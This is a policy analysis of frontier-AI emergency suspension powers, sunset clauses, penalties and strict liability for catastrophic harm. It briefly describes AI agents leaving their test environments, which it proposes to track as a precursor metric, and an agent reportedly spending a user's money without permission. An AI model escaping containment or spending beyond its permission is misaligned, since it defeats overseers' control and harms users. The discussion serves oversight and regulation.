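The group loses access to the model 11 hours before the planned attack under the first design, but only two hours before it under the second. If the group needed until 3 pm to finish its malware, only the first design would have stopped the group.

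Judges can move faster than this. On the morning of Saturday 15 March 2025, lawyers for five Venezuelan men asked a judge of the same Washington court to stop their deportation, and he did so within hours, before hearing from the government. The standard of proof may therefore matter more than speed. In the malware case, Commerce has the logs, a reference to midnight and an engineer's opinion that the malware is nearly complete by Saturday afternoon. It can't prove that the malware works, or that the company's own filter would arrive too late. A judge who owes Commerce no deference, and has to weigh the harm to the developer, could reasonably refuse.

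Among the other designs, the Kill Switch Act would not let Homeland Security act, because no covered incident has occurred. California's officials could act, because the company has refused to contain the danger. The European Commission could open a dialogue on Monday.

The blogger thezvi argues that officials should always be able to take a model down first and argue about it later, because some AI disasters can't be undone. He also argues that Cimino's comparison with workplaces counts against Cimino's own argument. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the Labor Secretary does have to go to court, but a judge can issue an order lasting up to five days without hearing the employer. A similar procedure for AI would remove much of the extra time that going to court takes, if the judge were allowed to act on incomplete evidence.

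Under a third arrangement, found in American surveillance law, the Attorney General can authorize emergency wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent at once but must apply to a special court within seven days. A statute on AI could make the Secretary's order lapse after, say, 72 hours unless a judge had confirmed it. In the grid case, the block would start at noon on Saturday, and Commerce would have until Tuesday to find out whether the malware worked. A president could still use the order to punish a company, but for three days instead of the 45 possible under the FRONTIER Act.

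### The cost of a needless suspension

Suppose a suspension of a very widely used model costs its customers and developer $50 million a day. Over 45 days, the full length of a provisional order, that is $2.25 billion. If the feared attack would cause $100 billion of damage, the suspension is worth its cost when it lowers the probability of the attack by more than 2.25 percentage points:

$2.25 billion ÷ $100 billion = 2.25%

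If the attack would destroy $1 billion of property, the suspension is never worth its cost, because even if it were certain to prevent the attack, it would save less than half of what it costs. Yet an attack that does just over $1 billion in damage meets the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophe.

Counting deaths changes the result, but not if an attack kills only the statutory minimum. At $13.7 million a life, the Department of Transportation's figure, an attack would have to kill about 165 people to justify a 45-day suspension that was certain to prevent it. For an epidemic that would kill a million people, lowering its probability by less than 0.02 percentage points would be enough to justify the suspension.

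Shorter and narrower measures need much less justification. The table assumes that blocking cyber requests from unverified customers costs $1 million a day and closing a group of suspicious accounts costs $10,000 a day in lost business and mistakes.

| Measure | Cost | Reduction needed, $100 billion loss | Reduction needed, $1 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full suspension, 135 days | $6.75 billion | 6.75 points | Never worth it |
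| Full suspension, 45 days | $2.25 billion | 2.25 points | Never worth it |
| Full suspension, 3 days | $150 million | 0.15 points | 15 points |
| Block on unverified cyber requests, 45 days | $45 million | 0.045 points | 4.5 points |
| Closing suspicious accounts, 45 days | $450,000 | 0.00045 points | 0.045 points |

A full suspension has to be better than the narrow block as well as better than doing nothing. Suppose there is a 3% chance of an attack that would cause $100 billion in damage, and that the block would reduce the chance to 0.5% and a full suspension to 0.1%. The block would prevent $2.5 billion of expected damage at a cost of $45 million. The suspension would prevent $2.9 billion at a cost of $2.25 billion. That is better than doing nothing, but it costs about $2.2 billion more than the block and prevents only $400 million more in expected damage.

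The answer changes if attackers can disguise their requests. If the block reduced the chance only from 3% to 2.8%, the full suspension would prevent a further $2.7 billion of expected damage and be worth the extra cost. A requirement to use the least restrictive measure, as California proposes, therefore has to mean the least restrictive measure that works, and officials need test results to identify it. They also need to know what other models can do, because suspending this one would hardly change the probability if the group could finish its malware with a rival's model.

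Given these figures, a statute should probably have more than one trigger. A modest chance of a $1 billion loss can justify closing accounts or blocking one type of request for a few weeks, but a long suspension of the whole model requires the risk of a much larger disaster. The FRONTIER Act allows both kinds of measure but sets the same threshold for them. The Kill Switch Act at least requires action in proportion to the incident. When officials write the rules on what companies must be able to do, they must also consider graduated steps, such as slowing a model down or disabling one ability.

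The same arithmetic affects how much proof the law should require. If a warning has a 1 in 20 chance of being genuine, and a suspension would stop a genuine $100 billion attack half the time, suspending the model lowers the probability of an attack by 2.5 percentage points, just enough to justify a 45-day suspension. Twenty such suspensions would cost $45 billion and prevent $50 billion of damage on average, although 19 of the 20 warnings would be false. A court that required an attack to be more likely than not would refuse all 20. But officials who were wrong 19 times would also lose the public's trust, and companies might begin to hide evidence from them. Lawmakers can reduce these problems by keeping the first order short and requiring better evidence for each extension.

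Some harms of suspension powers are harder to quantify. *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, mentions that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats in July to counter talk of an American technology "kill switch", after restrictions on foreign access to some models. A foreign hospital that fears losing its software overnight may buy a weaker product or download a model that no government can switch off.

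### Emergency powers in other fields

Constitutional lawyers have long disagreed about who should act first in an emergency. Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that a president should be able to declare an emergency after a terrorist attack, but only for a week or two, until Congress could vote. A simple majority could extend it for two months. The next two months would need 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%. Ackerman assumed that the first response to an attack would often be justified, and that the danger was an emergency becoming permanent because nobody had to make the case for it again.

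Congress could hardly vote every two months on a single AI model, but each renewal of a suspension could still be harder to obtain than the last. The first order could rest on a preliminary determination, the next on a written finding that a judge reviews, and any after that on strong evidence that no repair or narrower block would be enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, a final order is harder to issue than a provisional one, but the same official then applies the same test to every renewal.

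Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argue that in an emergency, judges should defer to the executive, which has better information and can act faster. They concede that governments make mistakes under pressure, but argue that judges are under the same pressure and know less. They also doubt the common claim that emergency powers only grow, since governments have often given them up when the danger passed.

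Their argument fits the first hours of the grid case well. It is weaker for AI than for terrorism in one important respect, because officials have no intelligence service that can see inside a model and rely largely on information from the company or a verifier it pays. An order may also apply to a single company that the administration is already quarrelling with, as it did in June, and a judge is better able to notice that than to assess malware.

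The American record gives some support to Ackerman. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to end emergencies that had run for decades. Under the Act an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress could originally end one by a vote of both houses. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about a different law, that Congress can't use such votes to bypass the president's veto. Since then Congress has in practice needed two thirds of each house to end an emergency the president wants to keep. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued. Presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran every year since 1979, and dozens of others remain in force.

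An expiry date did little there because the person who wanted the power could renew it with a signature. The FRONTIER Act is stronger because each renewal needs a new finding and the developer can challenge the renewal in court. But the Act still lets one official renew an order indefinitely.

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is much stricter. Ministers can make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting energy supplies, so the grid attack would qualify. The regulations must be urgent, necessary and proportionate. They lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them. Even with approval they lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones.

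Ministers never used this power in the Act's first twenty years, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. They relied instead on an older public health law and a new statute that Parliament passed in a few days. One minister explained that the government had known of the virus too early for it to count as an emergency under the 2004 Act. The safeguards may have worked as their drafters hoped, but ministers could act under another law with looser conditions. Officials could likewise ignore an AI statute with strict conditions and keep sending letters under export law, which is a good reason for the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause.

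China has put AI into its general emergency planning. The government's revised national emergency plan of February 2025 refers to AI safety, and in April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that the country needed early-warning and emergency-response systems for AI. Neither the plan nor Xi's remarks set out when officials may suspend a model or how a company could object. Officials may feel little need for such a clause, since the Cybersecurity Law already lets the State Council approve temporary limits on communications in an area after a serious incident. China's system is probably faster than any American design, but it has almost none of the protections for companies against mistaken orders in the table above.

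### Open models after release

All these powers work only if somebody can switch the model off, and nobody can do that once its developer has published the weights. If people have made 100,000 copies and officials get 99.9% of them deleted, an attacker can still use any of the remaining 100.

In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu says that his bill as written does not affect open-weight models. He calls them a difficult problem because after release "people just take them" and change whatever they want. The California report also accepts that models already on independent servers are hard to disable, as Al Bayan notes. A FRONTIER Act order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them. It could stop a developer from distributing more copies, but it would not bind an unrelated person who had already downloaded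 one.

Foreign developers make the limit more serious. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi models, which are close behind the leading American ones. An American order would have no practical force against Moonshot, which is based in Beijing. China's government could make domestic websites remove a model, but it couldn't recall the copies on servers in other countries.

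After a dangerous release, officials could still ask hosting sites to take down the model's files and cloud companies to refuse to run them, which would slow the less skilled attackers. They could also warn the operators of power grids and hospitals about the weaknesses the model can exploit.

Suspending a model is more effective before its weights are published. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict a model during development or internal use, so an order could prevent the release of its weights. But the Secretary would need evidence by then, and a company may publish the weights on the day it announces the model. A legislature could require developers of frontier models to offer them through their own servers for a period, perhaps 60 days, before publishing the weights. If somebody found a serious jailbreak in that time, officials could still suspend the model. Attackers using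 open models would be two months further behind defenders, but researchers and small companies would also get the weights two months later, and the rule would not bind Moonshot either.

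## Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews

The FRONTIER Act's 45-day and 90-day limits apply to single orders. A sunset clause makes a whole law, or a part or power within it, expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires someone to re-examine a law by a set date but leaves it in force. AI laws and drafts contain four devices of this kind, which differ in what happens if the legislature does nothing.

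| Device | If the legislature does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry of a whole statute | The law ends | Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act |
| Expiry of one power | The rest of the law continues without it | Powers of the federal testing center, in the Great American AI Act draft |
| Review | The law stays as it is | Article 112 of the EU AI Act; California's yearly report under SB 53 |
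| Expiry of preemption | State laws apply again | Limits on state AI laws, in the Great American AI Act draft |

A 2024 Utah law requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI. It was due to expire in May 2025, but the legislature extended it to July 2027. California's SB 53 has no end date, and the state's yearly report on the law's definitions is only advisory.

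Under Article 112 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. It must also evaluate the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that, but the Act stays in force whatever the Commission finds. Article 97 limits the Commission's power to amend parts of the Act, including the computation threshold, to five years from August 2024. The power then continues for another five years unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

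Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026, seven weeks before they introduced the FRONTIER Act. Section 121 would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Mollenkamp reports in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* that the powers of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would also have ended three years after enactment. The center was to license outside verifiers of developers' safety measures, and Mollenkamp mentions no end date for developers' duty to hire one. If Congress had let those powers expire, developers might still have needed a licensed verifier when no agency could license any.

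An end date for preemption puts the burden on companies that want a single national law to get Congress to act again. If Congress deadlocks, the public keeps some protection because state laws apply again, since preemption normally suspends a state law without repealing it. But three years is long enough for a state to close the office that enforced its law, and Congress could extend the period. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" despite the time limit.

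### Temporary laws when knowledge is poor

Legislators who wrote AI laws in 2025 could not know how capable models would be in 2028 or which safeguards would work. Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) recommends temporary laws for such new risks. When a law expires, the legislature can use what it has learned since the first vote to decide whether to renew it. Companies often know more than legislators about a risk, and they have more reason to be honest if they must face the same legislators again in a few years. Gersen also points out that people tend to overestimate a danger that has just frightened them. An expiry date lets the legislature respond at once without committing itself for decades.

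Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, makes a similar case about financial law. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* describes a pattern in which Congress acts during a crisis, knows little about its causes, and adopts ready-made solutions that fit the problem badly. The flaws then last because American laws are hard to repeal. Romano (2013), in *Regulating in the Dark*, proposes scheduling a reconsideration of the law and letting regulators waive rules so that they can try alternatives on a small scale.

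The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás develops the idea of trying alternatives in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014). A law with an ordinary sunset clause applies to everyone until it expires, whereas an experimental law applies to a limited group for a limited time. The legislature then evaluates the results before deciding whether to extend the law to others. For example, a state could require three of six large developers to report near misses involving weapons for two years, then compare how quickly the two groups fixed dangerous jailbreaks. With only six companies, the comparison would be rough, and the three that had to report would complain of unequal treatment.

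Romano's description would fit a law that Congress rushed through after a first AI catastrophe. It fits SB 53 less well, because California had spent a year rethinking its approach after the veto of SB 1047, and no catastrophe had occurred. Gersen concedes that before a risk materializes, the public may demand too little legislation. If so, neglect is more likely than overreaction, which is the error an expiry date protects against.

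### The advantage to opponents

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, rejects Romano's remedy in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), an article about the American law that tightened financial regulation after the crisis of 2008. He argues that the public follows financial regulation for a short time after a crash, while the financial industry always follows it. Regulation is therefore strictest just after a crisis and weakens as memories fade. A sunset clause would bring the law up for renewal when its supporters had lost interest. Its opponents could then end it by preventing a vote, instead of having to win one to repeal it.

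Even a popular law may not survive repeated renewal votes. If a law comes up for renewal every five years and has an 80% chance of being renewed each time, it has a 41% chance of surviving four renewals (0.8^4).

Gersen accepts that expiry gives a law's opponents a convenient opportunity. He also notes that companies may comply less fully with a law they expect to end. Suppose a developer needs two years and $200 million to build a data center secure enough to stop a foreign government from stealing its models. If the duty expires after three years, the developer may get only one year of compliance for its money, so it might make cheaper improvements and wait for the duty to expire. The legislature would see little improvement and might conclude that the duty didn't work, even though the expiry date had caused the poor result.

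Kysar (2011) doubts that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. More recent evidence on American state laws is mixed. In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Jones and Quandt link expiry dates for agencies to fairly consistent gains, but find that a date becomes symbolic if legislators renew out of habit.

### How little quiet years reveal

Gersen's argument about learning assumes that time supplies evidence. For a rare catastrophe, however, the main observation at the renewal date will probably be that nothing happened. If the yearly probability of a catastrophe is *p*, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of *n* quiet years is:

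(1 − p)^n

If catastrophic misuse has a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance of five years without it is 0.98^5, or about 90%. Five quiet years therefore give a legislator little evidence that the risk isn't serious.

The same formula shows which probabilities a quiet period can rule out. If the yearly probability were 53%, there would be only a 5% chance of four quiet years, so observing them rules out probabilities above 53% at the usual 95% confidence level. The exact bound for four years is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), and the bound falls slowly as the quiet period gets longer.

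| Quiet years | Yearly probabilities ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Above 95% |
| 4 | Above 53% |
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 25 | Above 11% |
| 149 | Above 2% |

A legislator can also start from an opinion and update it. Suppose she thinks the yearly probability of catastrophic misuse is equally likely to be 2%, which would justify the law, or 0.1%, which would not. After five years without such an event, she should put the chance of the higher figure at about 48% instead of 50%, so the five years should hardly affect her vote.

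Years without a catastrophe also don't show whether the law is working. If the law halves a 2% annual risk, the chance of five years without a catastrophe rises from 90% to 95%. Supporters will credit the law and opponents will say there was never any danger, and the record will fit both explanations almost equally well.

The risk may also grow as models improve. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe is 0.2% in the first year and doubles every year. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is then 94%, but the risk in the sixth year alone is 6.4%, more than in the first five combined. A law that expired after five years would lapse just as it became most useful.

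### Four kinds of expiring law

Congress has put end dates on several laws about rare, severe risks. For example, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required about 3,200 high-risk sites to protect dangerous chemicals against theft and attack. Congress authorized the program in 2006 for three years and then kept extending it. On 25 July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension, but Senator Rand Paul objected to a quick vote in the Senate, and the program lapsed on 28 July. Federal officials could no longer require inspections or check people with access to the chemicals against a list of suspected terrorists. They had been checking about 9,000 names a month. Two years later, Congress had still not revived the program.

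The lapse also ended the inspections, which were the best evidence of whether the program was useful. More than a third of them had found at least one gap in a plant's security. Without them, the government can't tell whether plants are leaving more gaps open, and the absence of an attack is weak evidence either way.

Terrorism insurance had the opposite history. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism or charged far more for it, so in 2002 Congress agreed to share very large losses with them for three years. Gersen explains that legislators saw the shortage as temporary. Congress has nevertheless renewed the program four times, shifting more of the risk back to insurers, and the 2019 renewal runs to the end of 2027. The program lapsed once, for 12 days from the end of 2014, after Senator Tom Coburn held up the renewal bill over an unrelated provision on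 licensing insurance agents. The government had paid no claims under the program by the 2019 renewal, but Congress kept it because insurers and property owners wanted the protection and lobbied for it.

The PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the 2001 attacks, gave investigators new surveillance powers. About half of them were to expire at the end of 2005. After a short extension, Congress made 14 of these permanent in March 2006. It kept extending the few that still had end dates, including a power to obtain business records, which the government used to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the collection in 2013. When the power came up for renewal in 2015, Senator Rand Paul blocked an extension and it lapsed on 1 June. The next day Congress restored it in a narrower form that ended bulk collection. The remaining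 temporary powers expired in March 2020, and Congress has not revived them, though investigators could keep using them in cases that had already begun.

The 2015 reform is good evidence for sunset clauses. Defenders of bulk collection needed a new law to keep it, which gave critics leverage they would not have had if the power had been permanent. But the critics also needed Snowden's disclosures. In 2011, when the program was still secret, Congress extended the power for four years.

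Congress added Section 702, a foreign surveillance power, in 2008. In April 2026, attempts to renew it for 18 months and for five years both failed (Associated Press, *Trump signs bill extending controversial surveillance powers until April 30*, 2026), so Congress extended it for a few days and then for another 45. It expired in June. Existing court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027, and the Director of National Intelligence testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection (Banner and Backbone, *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*). An expiry date can therefore have little immediate effect if permissions that officials already hold remain valid after the law expires.

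The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the sunset example closest to AI regulation. It protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats with the government or one another. Its ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025 during a dispute over government funding. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that the law lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026. Short extensions have since moved the deadline to 11 December 2026.

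Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, will not accept a long renewal of the cyber information-sharing law without a provision to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The House has passed a defense bill that would extend the law through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November.

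Observers disagree about the damage. CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) reports that the first lapse slowed sharing, that companies consulted lawyers more often, and that a health-sector security officer noticed less willingness to tell the government about threats. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", although the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. Both accounts rest on a few people's impressions. Warnings that companies never send leave no record, so a real loss could be hard to detect.

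Mayer Brown (2025) explains that information companies shared before CISA 2015 lapsed stayed protected, but information they shared afterward was not. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (Brown, 2026) describes the February renewal as retroactive to the original expiry. That helped companies that had kept sharing, but they couldn't have counted on it at the time. An AI incident law with an end date would need a clause that, after the law expires, keeps earlier reports confidential and protects the employees who made them. Otherwise, companies and employees might report less as the date approached.

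The deadline also has not led Congress to change much in the act except its expiry date. The act does not specifically address AI, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) sets out options for broadening the act's definitions. Daniel wants the act to cover distillation attacks on AI models. CNAS concludes that the sunset has created uncertainty and has not reliably led to reform, and it recommends making the law permanent or extending it for much longer.

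Coffee expected industry to exploit expiry dates, but business groups wanted to keep the chemical, insurance and cyber laws. The obstacles to renewal were a few senators with other demands and a fight over government funding. A legislature could reduce the risk of a lapse by guaranteeing a vote on renewal before the deadline, with limited debate and no unrelated amendments. But one Congress can't reliably bind the next to such a procedure, because each house can change its own rules.

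### What to measure before a renewal vote

A power to suspend models is a better candidate for expiry than a duty to report incidents. If the suspension power mistakenly stays in force, a president can use it against a company he dislikes. An unneeded reporting duty makes developers file some useless reports, but letting the duty lapse by mistake deprives the government of information it needs to judge the rest of the law. A legislature could therefore set expiry dates for suspension powers and preemption, and keep reporting duties in force with a scheduled review.

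Because catastrophes are rare, the review should measure something that happens more often. A federal watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, did this when it reviewed the telephone-records program in January 2014. It examined individual investigations, rather than whether terrorists had attacked, and found none involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference. A review of an AI law could similarly trace what happened to each incident report, including whether officials warned anyone and whether a developer fixed a fault because of it.

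Precursors can show a trend within a few years. Suppose developers' agents leave their test environments 40 times in ten million hours of use before the law takes effect, and 15 times in the same number of hours three years later. If the true rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a fall this large less than one time in 1,000. Reviewers should use rates, since the number of incidents may rise just because people use more agents. They also need to check developers' logs, because better monitoring can make a careful company look worse, and a company that wants the law to end may search less hard for incidents just before the vote.

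Test results depend less on what companies choose to report. Each year an independent team could spend the same number of hours trying to get every leading model to help with a weapon or a cyberattack. If the team succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts in the first year and five of 100 in the fourth, safeguards would have improved against that team's methods. The team would have to update those methods as attackers did, and rerun some old ones to keep the years comparable. To separate the law's effect from general progress, it could also test models from developers the law doesn't cover. The statute has to require a first round of tests before the duties begin, or the reviewers will have no baseline.

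Reviewers can measure compliance costs from company accounts. If the law costs developers $50 million a year and the feared attack would cause $100 billion of damage, the law's expected benefit matches its cost once it lowers the yearly probability of an attack by 0.05 percentage points. Legislators would still have to judge whether the law lowers the probability by that much. A large fall in the testers' success rate would make such a reduction plausible. If the rate had not changed after four years, legislators would have a reason to rewrite the duties, even if no attack had occurred.

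## Penalties, liability and insurance for losses too large to pay

Fines and lawsuits give companies a reason to be careful, but that incentive stops growing once the harm exceeds what the law can collect. Suppose a developer skips a safety test, creating a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss, or $10 million in expected harm. If the state could fine the developer only after the loss, and by at most $1 million, the expected fine would be $10,000. A developer that considered only the fine would not pay $20,000 for the test, even though it would prevent $10 million in expected harm.

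Victims can sue for far more than $1 million, but they can't collect more than the company has. A company worth $20 billion that risks a $500 billion loss bears at most 4% of it. The largest developers are worth more than $20 billion, but much of their value is expected future profit, which would shrink quickly after a catastrophe.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a person or company that can't pay a court's award "judgment-proof". The economist Steven Shavell analyzed the effect on safety in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company treats any loss larger than its assets as equal to them, so it takes too little care. It also has little reason to insure against losses it would never have to pay.

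Suppose a $100 million security upgrade would lower the chance of the $500 billion loss from 1% to 0.9%. The upgrade would prevent $500 million of expected harm, five times its cost. Under strict liability, where the company pays for the harm however careful it was, the upgrade would lower the company's expected payment only from $200 million to $180 million. The company would be spending $100 million to save $20 million, so it doesn't buy the upgrade.

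Shavell found that a negligence rule can work better for such a company, because a careful company owes nothing. If courts treat the upgrade as part of reasonable care, buying it saves the company the whole $200 million, and the upgrade is worth its price. But the victims must be able to prove what the company should have done. If they had less than an even chance of winning, the upgrade would save the company less than $100 million, and the company would again not buy it.

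Managers have other reasons to prevent a catastrophe, since they don't want to kill anyone or lose their company. These reasons may be strong, but they don't depend on the law, and a company close to bankruptcy may take risks that a secure one would refuse.

In an earlier article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell concluded that rules made in advance have an advantage over lawsuits when the party causing harm can't pay for it or is likely to escape suit. A regulator can require the $100 million upgrade whatever the company is worth. But the company saves $100 million by disobeying, so the regulator needs either a penalty larger than that or a court order forcing the company to comply. If regulators detect only half of such breaches, the penalty has to exceed $200 million.

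### What the penalty clauses punish

| Law or bill | What it punishes | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Missing or inadequate documents, false statements, unreported incidents, breaking one's own safety framework | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act as amended | The same | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties | Breach of duties on frameworks, audits, reports and verification | $1 million per violation per day |
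| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Disobeying an order | $10 million per violation per day |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Intentional or negligent breach of a duty, refusing information or access, ignoring a measure the Commission has requested | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All these clauses penalize breaches of duty, and several also penalize concealment, but none sets a fine for the harm itself. A developer that fully complied with SB 53 would pay no penalty under it after an attack that killed thousands. If the developer had broken a duty, a court could take the deaths into account, because the penalty depends on "the severity of the violation", according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The penalty still couldn't exceed $1 million per violation.

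The state penalties are very small compared with the $100 million upgrade. The European fine could reach $300 million for a company with $10 billion in turnover, which is enough to change the decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, a breach would cost more than the upgrade after 100 days if the Attorney General sought the maximum penalty. The states considered stronger penalties. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of computation for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a training run that cost $140 million, those limits would be $14 million and $42 million. The RAISE Act's maximums were $10 million and $30 million until the governor's amendments cut them to $1 million and $3 million.

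The FRONTIER Act counts each day of a violation separately, which matters most when a developer conceals an incident. Under the bill, a developer that hides a reportable incident for 90 days after the deadline would risk $90 million. SB 53's penalty section does not specify whether such a delay is one violation or many. If a court counted it as one, the developer would risk $1 million, which may be less than it expects to lose in lawsuits if it reports the incident.

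The state laws require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but their penalty sections cover only large developers. A start-up with a frontier model and $30 million in revenue could therefore hide an incident without risking a fine under either law's penalty section. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would let the federal government fine any frontier developer. Attorneys general of states that opt in could also sue for the penalty, but not during a federal suit over the same violation.

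The only criminal penalty in the FRONTIER Act is up to ten years in prison for willfully violating an emergency order or getting someone else to violate one. Prison partly avoids the judgment-proof problem, because an executive can't escape it through the company's bankruptcy. But the penalty applies only after the Secretary has issued an order, so it gives executives no extra reason to find the danger before then.

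### Strict liability above a harm threshold

Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would impose strict liability by declaring the development, training and release of frontier models an "abnormally dangerous activity", as courts do with blasting. Once the harm passed the bill's threshold, victims would have to show that the AI model caused it, but not that its design was defective. The institute argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory.

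Under the bill, every frontier developer that contributed to the model is liable for the whole loss. If one laboratory trained a model, another improved it, and the second is bankrupt, the victims can collect everything from the first. A developer that publishes a model's weights remains liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions. The bill also cancels contracts that make customers cover the developer's liability. Ordinary businesses that build on a model are exempt from the bill, but other laws still apply to them.

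SB 3444, an Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, would limit lawsuits against developers over critical harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the limit would apply if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Experts told Fortune in April that the bill was markedly weak and unlikely to pass. It would reward publishing reports, but because its protection starts only when the harm is large, a developer that was careless but not reckless could owe less for a catastrophe than for a small accident.

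Strict liability is hard to apply in misuse cases mainly because a criminal comes between the model and the harm. The model bill prevents a developer from arguing that its model acted on its own, but it has no clause about a user who acts deliberately. It also excludes developers whose contribution was too remote to count as a legal cause. In the office chatbot case, the company would argue that the employee caused the deaths, much as it would in an ordinary negligence suit. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* expressly provides that nothing in it prevents a large developer from claiming that another person is responsible for the harm.

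Courts have reached different conclusions about strict liability when people misuse other dangerous products. In 1978 Alaska's Supreme Court held a company strictly liable after thieves blew up its stored explosives to hide their theft, because such a crime was foreseeable. But most American courts have refused to make gun manufacturers strictly liable for shootings, partly because they regard the shooting, not the sale, as the dangerous activity. In this respect, a chatbot sold to millions of people looks more like the gun, while a model stolen from a poorly guarded server looks more like the explosives.

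In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) suggest a compromise based on the nuclear industry, where operators are liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' own security was inadequate. They think AI companies should similarly remain responsible when others misuse their systems. The nuclear rule as they describe it applies only when security was inadequate, so it would help victims of misuse less than full strict liability would.

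A drafter who wanted the model bill to cover misuse could add that a user's crime is no defense if the model materially contributed to the harm. The developer could then fairly object that the attacker might have succeeded anyway. If experts thought the model had raised his chance of success from 1% to 4%, a court could assign the developer three quarters of the damage:

(4% − 1%) ÷ 4% = 75%

The experts' estimates would be rough, but without some such rule the developer would pay either everything or nothing.

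Even a perfect rule on causation would do nothing to solve the judgment-proof problem. The model bill requires no insurance, so a company worth $20 billion would still bear at most 4% of a $500 billion loss.

### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that if nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe, courts should award them earlier, in cases where the same kind of failure caused less harm. Courts would add punitive damages to the victims' compensation to reflect the uninsurable risk that the developer had taken.

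A small accident can reveal a risk of losses too large to pay. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) mentions that Operator, an experimental OpenAI agent, reportedly spent someone's money without permission, and that the same failure of safeguards might have allowed much larger losses.

Suppose a flaw in a company's monitoring creates a 10% chance of a $100 million accident and a 0.1% chance of a $500 billion catastrophe. If the company is worth $20 billion, victims of the catastrophe could never collect the other $480 billion. The expected value of that uncollectable loss is $480 million (0.1% × $480 billion). To make the company face it in advance, a court would have to award this much in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened:

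$480 million ÷ 10% = $4.8 billion

The company can pay the award, and it now has a reason to fix its monitoring even if it wouldn't survive a catastrophe. Unlike a fine for breaking a listed duty, the award also encourages it to look for dangers that no legislator thought of.

The calculation depends heavily on the 0.1%. If the jury overestimated it tenfold, the award would be $48 billion, more than the company is worth. American law is also an obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a condition Weil would drop for this purpose. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that few awards of ten or more times the victims' compensation would satisfy the Constitution, and the award here is 48 times that compensation. A statute authorizing such awards would help, but it wouldn't settle the constitutional question.

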